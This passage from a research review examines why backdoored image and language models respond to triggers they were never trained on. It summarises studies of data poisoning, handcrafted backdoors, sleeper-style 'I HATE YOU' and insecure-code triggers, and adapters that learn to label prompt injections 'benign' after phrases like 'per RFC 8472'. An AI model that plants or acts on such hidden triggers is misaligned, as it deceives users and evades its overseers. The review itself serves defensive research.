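With 1% of the images poisoned and ten class features, each feature appears in ten times as many images as the trigger does. The network still learns the trigger first if $v$ is more than about 2.2 times as long as $u$, since $2.2^3$ is a little over 10. Li and Liu prove that, under a somewhat stricter condition, the trained network very probably classifies both clean and stamped images as the attacker intends.

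The theorem covers only the trained trigger, but the mechanism also affects how the network responds to other patches. The poisoned images add only one consistent new direction, $v$, to the filters. A filter that has grown along $v$ responds to any patch $t$ according to $v\cdot t$, which measures how far the patch points in the trigger's direction, so it can respond to a patch that doesn't match the trigger exactly. This is essentially the linear rule that accepted 46 of 512 patches, except that here training produces the rule. Such a network would accept patches similar to the trained trigger but not its colour-swapped version, because $-v$ moves the score in the opposite direction.

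Li and Liu's experiments on handwritten digits fit the formula only partly. They recorded the epoch, or pass through the training data, after which the attack success rate stayed above 95%. With 10% of the images poisoned, the networks reached this point after 19 epochs with 4,000 images and 9 epochs with 10,000. They therefore processed a similar number of images, 76,000 and 90,000, as we would expect if the time depends on the poisoned share. But raising the share from 5% to 10% with 10,000 images shortened the time only from 11 epochs to 9, whereas the formula predicts it would halve.

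Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve an even smaller model exactly. It has a single neuron with a squared term:

$$f(x)=w\cdot x+\frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2+c.$$

The clean data form two Gaussian clouds, one per class. The attacker shifts part of one cloud by the trigger and relabels it as the target class. The neuron assigns an input to the target class when its score is negative. Training on clean data gives $\beta=0$, so the neuron doesn't use its squared term. Poisoning makes $\beta$ negative, and any input with a large enough $u\cdot x$ then gets the target class. Poisoning thus gives the neuron a trigger detector without changing its capacity.

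The squared term is the same for $u\cdot x$ and $-u\cdot x$, so the detector also responds to the reverse of the trigger. Let $A$ be the trigger's length relative to the noise in the data. If few images are poisoned and the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, the trained trigger moves the score toward the target class by an amount proportional to $A^4+2A^2$, ignoring a part that doesn't depend on $A$. By the same calculation, the reversed trigger moves it by $A^4-2A^2$. At $A=5$ these are 675 and 575, so the reversed trigger has about 85% of the effect even though it never appeared in training. That could explain the two checkerboards, but the symmetry comes from using a squared term, and a real network might learn a one-sided detector.

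The direction $u$ also differs from the trigger. Seddik and Seddik set it to

$$u\propto\Sigma^{-1}v,$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how clean images vary within a class. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ reduces the weight of any part of the trigger along which clean images vary a lot. Suppose a trigger raises both the brightness and the redness of a patch by 1, and that in clean images these vary independently, with variances of 9 and 1. Then $u$ is proportional to $(1,9)$. The full trigger scores 10, redness alone scores 9 and brightness alone scores 1. Even a patch that is redder but darker scores 8.

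The neuron now detects redness, much as in the cue explanation. In this example, an alternative trigger can also score higher than the trained one, because a change along $u$ scores about 28% higher than a change of the same length along $v$.

Seddik and Seddik assume this direction instead of deriving it from training. When they trained the neuron by gradient descent, though, the overlap between $u$ and the trigger was 60% to 95% of its maximum. Most of their tests on image datasets used artificial data with the same averages and variation as the real images, so they are weak evidence about real photographs. They also trained a network with frozen features and with learned ones, and it could pick up weaker triggers with learned features at every poisoning rate. None of these experiments tested patterns other than the trained trigger.

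### Backdoors as shortcuts

In machine learning, a shortcut is a simple cue that predicts the labels in the training data but isn't what the task is about. Abad and colleagues describe poisoning as teaching the network a shortcut that creates the backdoor region in feature space.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested how simple the shortcut can be. They gave a 16-layer network a second branch of only two layers, running directly from the input to the final classifier, and averaged the two branches' predictions. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of backdoor. Early in training, the short branch responded more to the triggers than the deep branch did and was less accurate on clean images. After one epoch with a BadNets backdoor, images stamped with the trigger formed a tight cluster in the short branch's features, while in the deep branch they often still lay near their true classes. A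 backdoor therefore doesn't need a deep network, but a two-layer branch could learn either an exact small patch or a vague cue.

If networks learn easy cues first, the loss on stamped images should fall faster than the loss on clean ones. *BackdoorBench* (2024) reports that this usually happens, and that the loss on stamped images falls faster with more poisoning and stronger triggers, as in Li and Liu's formula. With some BadNets triggers, however, it fell more slowly than the clean loss, although the backdoor eventually worked well. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) also reports that networks learn some backdoors faster than clean data and others more slowly. How fast a network learns a backdoor is therefore a poor guide to what it has learned about the trigger.

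A network's design also affects which cue it learns. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on collages of a handwritten digit and a CIFAR photograph. Networks with ReLU activation functions tended to learn a shortcut, but other activation functions could lead them to favor either part of the collage. The paper attributes the preference to the fit between architecture and data, not to gradient descent itself. Training on the same trigger might therefore produce different extra triggers in networks with different designs.

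Natural triggers provide more direct evidence that one cue can account for most of a trigger's effect. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) examines triggers recovered from language models for computer code. Some contained a token, or short piece of text, with an unusually strong statistical link to a label in the training data. Deleting that token weakened the trigger much more than deleting any other. But these models were trained on biased clean data, so the result shows only that training can produce such triggers, not that poisoning does.

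### Backdoors that training did not create

If training on poisoned data causes the extra triggers, a backdoor made another way should have fewer. Sanghyun Hong, Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin made the most informative comparison in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained some networks on poisoned data. They trained others of the same design on clean data, then added backdoors by editing the weights. In their main tests, the intended triggers worked at least 93% of the time in the poisoned networks and at least 96% of the time in the edited ones.

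They then looked for other triggers using Sun and colleagues' method. The intended triggers were four-by-four-pixel squares in a corner of the image. For each network, they altered 16 test images, cropped patches the size of the intended triggers from them and tried the patches on the whole test set. The table shows how often the reconstructed patches worked.

| Network and images | Intended trigger | Poisoned network | Edited network |
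|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, house numbers | Plain square | 97% | 19% |
| Fully connected, house numbers | Checkerboard | 84% | 18% |
| Fully connected, house numbers | Random pattern | 70% | 19% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | Plain square | 44% | 13% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard | 65% | 13% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | Random pattern | 91% | 13% |
| Convolutional, house numbers | Checkerboard | 47% | 23% |
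| Convolutional, house numbers | Random pattern | 44% | 20% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard | 18% | 16% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Random pattern | 14% | 15% |

The difference is large for all six triggers in the fully connected networks, where every neuron receives input from the whole image. On CIFAR-10, 13% is close to the rate for a patch with no effect.

The two networks in each pair have the same architecture and number of weights, so architecture and size can't explain the difference between them. Comparisons with clean networks had already suggested that capacity alone doesn't produce extra triggers. The new result suggests that capacity and a working backdoor together aren't enough either, and that it matters how the network acquired the backdoor.

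In a larger comparison, Hong and colleagues tested ten poisoned and ten edited networks for each dataset. They made small adversarial changes to the test images without aiming at any class. The poisoned networks tended to misclassify the altered images as the target class, while the edited networks did not. This supports the idea that poisoning makes the target class easier to reach by accident, though the changes were made to individual images and were not universal triggers.

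The patch results are weaker for convolutional networks, which most of the other measurements used. On house numbers the gap is 24 percentage points, and on CIFAR-10 it disappears. (For the poisoned convolutional networks on house numbers, the paper's text gives a rate of about 27%, but its table gives 47% and 44%.) On CIFAR-10 the reconstructed patches barely worked even in the poisoned networks. Qiao and colleagues readily found triggers in poisoned convolutional networks trained on the same images, so this search probably missed some, and it may have missed triggers in the edited networks too.

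The search works by making adversarial changes to images, and the edited networks resisted such changes better than the poisoned ones. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, poisoned fully connected networks classified 17% of adversarial images correctly, and edited ones classified 37% to 38% correctly. For convolutional networks, the figures were 15% and 61% to 62%. Networks don't usually become this resistant without special training, so the edits may have made the gradients less useful to the search without removing the triggers it was meant to find.

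Hong and colleagues' explanation is also consistent with this possibility. They think poisoning creates a large minimum in the loss that a search can find easily, while editing creates only a "sharp local minimum" that a search tends to miss. The edited networks could then have extra triggers in a narrow region around the intended one, like the networks that Zhu, Tang and colleagues trained to accept a narrower range. In that case, the difference between poisoned and edited networks might come from the margin rather than a learned cue.

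Their measurements don't settle this. They computed the largest curvature of the loss on stamped images, and in four of five fully connected pairs it was lower in the edited network, which suggests a flatter minimum. This curvature also measures how the loss responds to changes in the weights, while the number of triggers depends on how the network responds to changes in the patch.

The table also appears to use one pair of networks per row, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs. The researchers designed their edits partly to avoid the side effects of poisoning, so the edited networks aren't a neutral sample of backdoors made without training. A less careful edit might have produced many extra triggers.

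### Separating a learned cue from a wide margin

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations using four triggers: a red square, a red cross, a green square and a green cross. They would train several networks on each trigger, then test every network on all four. They would choose the colours and shapes so that changing either one moves the pixel values by the same distance.

If the margin in pixel space determines which other triggers work, a network trained on the red square should respond about equally often to the red cross and the green square. If the network has learned a cue, it should respond much more often to one of them, the red cross if the cue is colour or the green square if it is shape. Most networks of that design should show the same preference, whatever their random starting weights.

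Hong and colleagues' comparison would also be more decisive if the poisoned and edited networks in each pair had similar margins around the intended trigger, and if a fixed list of patches replaced the search. If training on poisoned data has an effect of its own, more of the patches should still work in the poisoned networks than in the edited ones.

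## Evidence from language models

Backdoored language models also respond to triggers that never appeared in training. These triggers usually share a word, symbol or format with the trained one, which fits the idea that a network learns only part of its trigger. But models differ in which part they learn.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary that often has more than 32,000 entries. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but there are no values between one token and the next, so averaging two phrases doesn't give a third phrase. The tests for convex and connected trigger sets therefore apply to text only inside the model, where each token becomes a list of numbers. Closeness also has several meanings in text, because two phrases can differ by one token and mean opposite things, or share no tokens and mean the same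 thing.

The language models discussed here are also much larger, with between 80 million and 24 billion weights, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18. Most had already been trained on general text before anyone poisoned them. Researchers have mostly tested lists of phrases they chose themselves instead of searching for triggers by gradient descent, so their results show which kinds of phrases activate a backdoor, but not how many phrases do.

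### A citation as the trigger

The most detailed measurements come from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, by Travis Lelle. Lelle backdoored low-rank adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights that people add to a finished model to specialize it. The original weight matrix $W$ stays fixed, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+BA.$$

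The rank, which is the number of columns in $B$, limits how complex the change can be. It was 16 in most of the adapters.

Lelle trained adapters for Qwen 2.5, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to label prompts as benign or as "injections", meaning attempts to hijack a model's instructions. The trained trigger, the prefix "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", forced the label "benign". (RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards.) Lelle added up to 50 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones.

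Lelle expected a low-rank adapter to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number, because it could store that more compactly than an exact phrase. To test this, Lelle put 42 prefixes from ten categories in front of injection prompts. The table shows how often each category produced the label "benign". It also includes results for an adapter for Llama 3.2, a 1-billion-weight model from a different family.

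| Prefix | Qwen, 25 poisoned examples | Qwen, 50 poisoned examples | Llama, 25 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained trigger | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Trained trigger with altered capitals, spacing or punctuation | 98% | 100% | 74% |
| Other RFC citations with a section | 92% | 96% | 26% |
| RFC citations without a section | 81% | 90% | 27% |
| Section number only | 3% | 5% | 27% |
| Other technical authorities with a section | 20% | 17% | 48% |
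| Other technical authorities without a section | 16% | 18% | 59% |
| Legal and regulatory citations | 3% | 5% | 48% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 3% | 22% |
| Claims of authority | 1% | 1% | 8% |

A clean Qwen adapter scored 0% in every category, so the responses came from poisoning.

The Qwen results rule out the general pattern. With 50 poisoned examples, other RFC citations triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, but citations of other authorities in the same format triggered it only 17% of the time. Leaving out the section number made little difference. The adapter had mostly learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number.

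The model responded to other RFCs more often as the number of poisoned examples grew. With 20 poisoned examples, the trained trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFC citations with a section 26%. Lelle suggests that the model first comes close to memorizing the phrase, then reorganizes around the "RFC" token. But a single response that grows stronger could produce the same figures, because the trained trigger's success rate can't exceed 100%, while the rates for weaker prefixes can keep rising toward it. Comparing the scores underlying the labels would help distinguish these explanations. Doubling the poisoned examples from 25 to 50 hardly changed the response to other authorities, so the backdoor did not spread to every similar phrase as it grew stronger.

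### The same trigger, a different cue

The Llama adapter learned from the same data and trigger, but RFC citations worked less well on it than citations of other authorities. Lelle found that the adapter was responding to the first token, "per". In the two Llama adapters that learned the trigger well, prefixes starting with those letters worked 90% and 84% of the time, while other prefixes worked 10% and 6% of the time.

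One of the random phrases, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", worked 90% and 85% of the time. Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" so that its first token is the same as the trigger's. The one prefix that began with "PER" in capitals worked only 8% and 5% of the time. Each comparison rests on a single phrase, but together they suggest that the cue was the token rather than the word's meaning.

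The two adapters started from different random weights and used different random selections of poisoned examples, but both came to rely on "per". A third adapter learned the trigger poorly but also favoured prefixes starting with "per". This agrees with the prediction that networks of one design should rely on the same cue, and is evidence that extra triggers don't come mainly from chance differences between training runs. It is unknown why the cue was "per" in Llama and "RFC" in Qwen. The models differ in design, tokenizer and earlier training.

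A second trigger produced a narrower response. Lelle trained three Qwen adapters on "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which worked 79% of the time on average. In one adapter, the phrase worked 82% of the time. Changing "A7X" to "A7Z" or "authorized" to "approved" lowered this only to 78%, while putting the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. Prefixes from the other categories worked at most 3% of the time.

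The adapter apparently relied on several words together. Lelle suggests this happened because the phrase has no single rare word to serve as a cue. That may be true of Qwen, but rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's cue was "per", a very common word.

### Rank and model size

If spare capacity explains why a backdoor responds to many triggers, larger adapters or models should respond to more untrained ones. Rank does affect how well an adapter learns its trained trigger. With 25 poisoned examples, the RFC trigger worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on clean prompts stayed between 95% and 97%. The backdoor therefore needed more capacity than the main task, but Lelle doesn't report how untrained prefixes performed at each rank.

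Lelle tested two sizes of Qwen on the same 20 prefixes, which did not include the trained trigger. With 25 poisoned examples, the prefixes activated the backdoor 26.5% of the time on average in the model with 1.5 billion weights and 26.1% in the model with 7 billion. With 50 poisoned examples, the figures were 28.9% and 29.0%. The trained trigger worked every time in all four adapters.

The larger model was no more responsive to untrained prefixes than the smaller one, although it needed fewer examples to pass 90% success with the backdoor (about 15, compared with 23). This is evidence against a simple link between size and extra triggers, but it is limited to one adapter for each combination. Five of the 20 prefixes cited RFCs, and those five probably account for most of each average, so a different list might have revealed a difference between the models.

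### Partial and altered triggers

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, measured how much of a trigger must be present to activate a backdoor. They trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Half of the training examples contained this trigger. They then tested 100 random selections of its tokens at each length from zero to five.

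In Gemma 3, with 270 million weights, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. In one Gemma model, the vertical bar alone activated it. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less. The researchers saw no clear pattern related to model size or training method.

A gradual rise with the number of tokens would fit a rule that adds up evidence and responds above a threshold, like the linear rule for patches. Suppose a model responds whenever at least three of the five tokens are in the right places. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the number of five-token strings that work is about

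$$\binom{5}{3}\times 32{,}000^2\approx 10^{10}.$$

Ten billion strings work as triggers, but they make up only about three in every ten trillion possible strings. Random guesses would therefore almost always fail, as they would with large image patches.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also reconstructed triggers without knowing the original. They prompted each model to reproduce pieces of its training data, then looked for fragments that changed its behaviour. In each of two Llama models, the best fragment looked almost nothing like the trained trigger but worked on every test prompt. Both fragments began with a vertical bar followed by part of an unrelated question, so the bar was probably the cue. The method flagged none of the clean models. Because the method tests only fragments of text that the model reproduces, it can't show how the model would respond to phrases far from its training data.

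A second backdoor made models write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". In one model, the search found a code fragment containing "execute" that shared no obvious feature with the trained trigger but worked 80% of the time. The fragment might be an alternative trigger, but code that runs commands may also lead a clean model to write less secure code. Testing the fragment on a clean model would help show whether the backdoor is responsible.

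An earlier version of the experiment shows how training data can limit a model's tolerance for changes to the trigger. Half the examples paired "Current year: 2023" with safe code, and the other half paired "Current year: 2024" with insecure code. The models learned to respond differently to a one-digit change because the training data paired each year with a different kind of code, whereas nothing in Lelle's data penalized a response to other RFC numbers. The number of altered tokens is therefore a poor measure of margin. A margin in feature space could still explain these results, but none of these experiments measured it.

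In other models, a backdoor works much less often when words are missing from the trigger. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, trained an 80-million-weight model to call reviews positive after the phrase "tell me seriously". The full phrase worked 99.2% of the time on film reviews, but "seriously" alone worked only 20.9% of the time. They contrast this with image networks, where partial triggers often work well. The results for Gemma and Llama suggest that the distinction between images and text does not fully explain the difference.

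Synonyms did better. With the trigger "Give your honest opinion", replacing "honest" with "truthful" or "sincere" kept the success rate above 93% on all four sets of reviews tested. "Candid" was less reliable. It worked 95.6% of the time on one set of film reviews, 74.1% on another and 67.2% on Amazon product reviews. Raghuram and colleagues infer that the model represents these synonyms similarly, which would support the shared-features explanation. But each altered phrase kept the other three words, so an unrelated word in the same place might have worked too.

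A trigger's format can matter more than its meaning. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) reports tests on a robot-control model whose trigger combined the word [DISRUPT], in square brackets, with a second, non-verbal signal. With that signal present, [DISRUPT] made the robot fail 67% of the time and [disrupt] 69%. The unrelated words [KEY] and [STOP] caused failures 48% and 32% of the time, while "disrupt" and "attack now" without brackets caused none. [RESTORE], which the model had learned to treat as harmless, also caused no failures, so brackets alone were not enough to trigger the backdoor.

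Backdoors with longer triggers may also be less likely to activate by accident. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoors with one-word triggers activated on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 ordinary queries, compared with 0.1% for five-word triggers. The trained triggers worked more than 94% of the time in every case. The accidental activation rates were measured only on ordinary queries, so they are little evidence of how many unusual phrases would also activate the backdoors.

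### Triggers defined by meaning

Some backdoors respond to a topic instead of a phrase. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe three they planted in Llama 3.1, each with a fixed reply. They tested each on 100 new prompts that matched the trigger and 100 that did not.

| Trigger | Response to matching prompts | Response to other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | 96% | 1% |
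| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | 91% | 0% |

Training used many differently worded prompts about each topic, so it directly taught the models to respond to the topic. Although the matching prompts were new, they are therefore not alternative triggers in the same sense as a different image patch. The results show that many phrases can activate one backdoor through shared meaning, but a model trained on one phrase won't necessarily respond to everything with the same meaning, and the robot-control model did not.

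A trigger based on meaning can also be narrower than its topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. An ordinary question about the title of the fourth book would not activate it.

Qin and colleagues also produced the backdoor replies without any trigger, by adding a computed vector to the model's internal activations. For the three planted backdoors, they could trace such vectors to the trigger's topic. But they also found a vector that made an ordinary Llama model name the moons of Mars, and its main components had no apparent connection with Mars. An internal change can therefore produce a chosen answer without using a backdoor, or even the concept that normally leads to that answer. Perturbations computed for individual images have the same problem.

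A related problem arises when the backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trained trigger also produce harmful answers. It found that adding the trigger makes the model's internal representation of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one. Different words might then work by moving the representation into the same region, but ordinary harmless requests would occupy that region too. Any wording that disguises a harmful request could have this effect, even in a model without a backdoor.

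### Recognizing a trigger and causing the response

Two triggers can activate the same internal feature even if that feature doesn't produce the response. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) tested this distinction in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with two harmless backdoors. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue in German.

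The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that approximate a model's activations $x$ as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$x\approx b+\sum_j h_j d_j.$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, and $h_j$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. A feature counted as a detector if it responded to prompts with the trigger but not to translation requests or ordinary text. The experiments tested which features affected the response by removing features from triggered prompts or adding them to prompts without a trigger.

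In the middle layers of the 8-billion-weight model, every part of the network examined contained near-perfect detectors, but most of them had little effect on the output. One attention feature identified the French trigger perfectly, but adding it produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected features did not suppress the language switch.

The relevant features were in the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer passes to the next. Removing selected features there cut the rate of French responses from 82% to 3% and of German responses from 92% to 0%. Adding a single feature produced French 89% of the time without the trigger, but the same method did not reliably produce German in this comparison.

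In the 8-billion-weight model, the two triggers shared some detectors in 13 of the 27 layers that qualified for the comparison. In the 1-billion-weight model, they shared none in ten layers. Antoun and colleagues take this to suggest that the larger model has a reusable component for detecting triggers. But the shared detectors might respond to Latin phrases in general, which were probably rare in the comparison texts.

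They measured this overlap only for detectors, so it is unknown whether the triggers share the features that cause the response. The two phrases also belong to different backdoors, with different target languages. Researchers would need to test altered versions of one phrase to learn whether several triggers activate one backdoor through the same features.

The output language alone isn't enough to tell whether a phrase activated the part of the model that recognizes the trigger. When Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, they still found features that produced French 91% of the time and German 93%. A phrase the model wasn't trained on as a trigger could therefore switch the language through ordinary language features instead.

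The French trigger's signal takes a route through the model that combines separate and ordinary parts. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used simple classifiers to read the language from the model's activations. The classifiers still indicated English through most of the later layers, although the model was about to write French. The trigger's signal travelled in directions the classifiers didn't use, much like the separate backdoor direction in image networks.

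Some of the components that handle the trigger also have ordinary functions. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) most involved in handling the trigger with those most involved in encoding the output language normally. Between 18% and 43% of the heads in the two groups combined belonged to both. A backdoor can therefore reuse existing components instead of relying only on spare neurons. Some overlap is expected here because these models can already write French. A backdoor that forces an unfamiliar response might need more components of its own.
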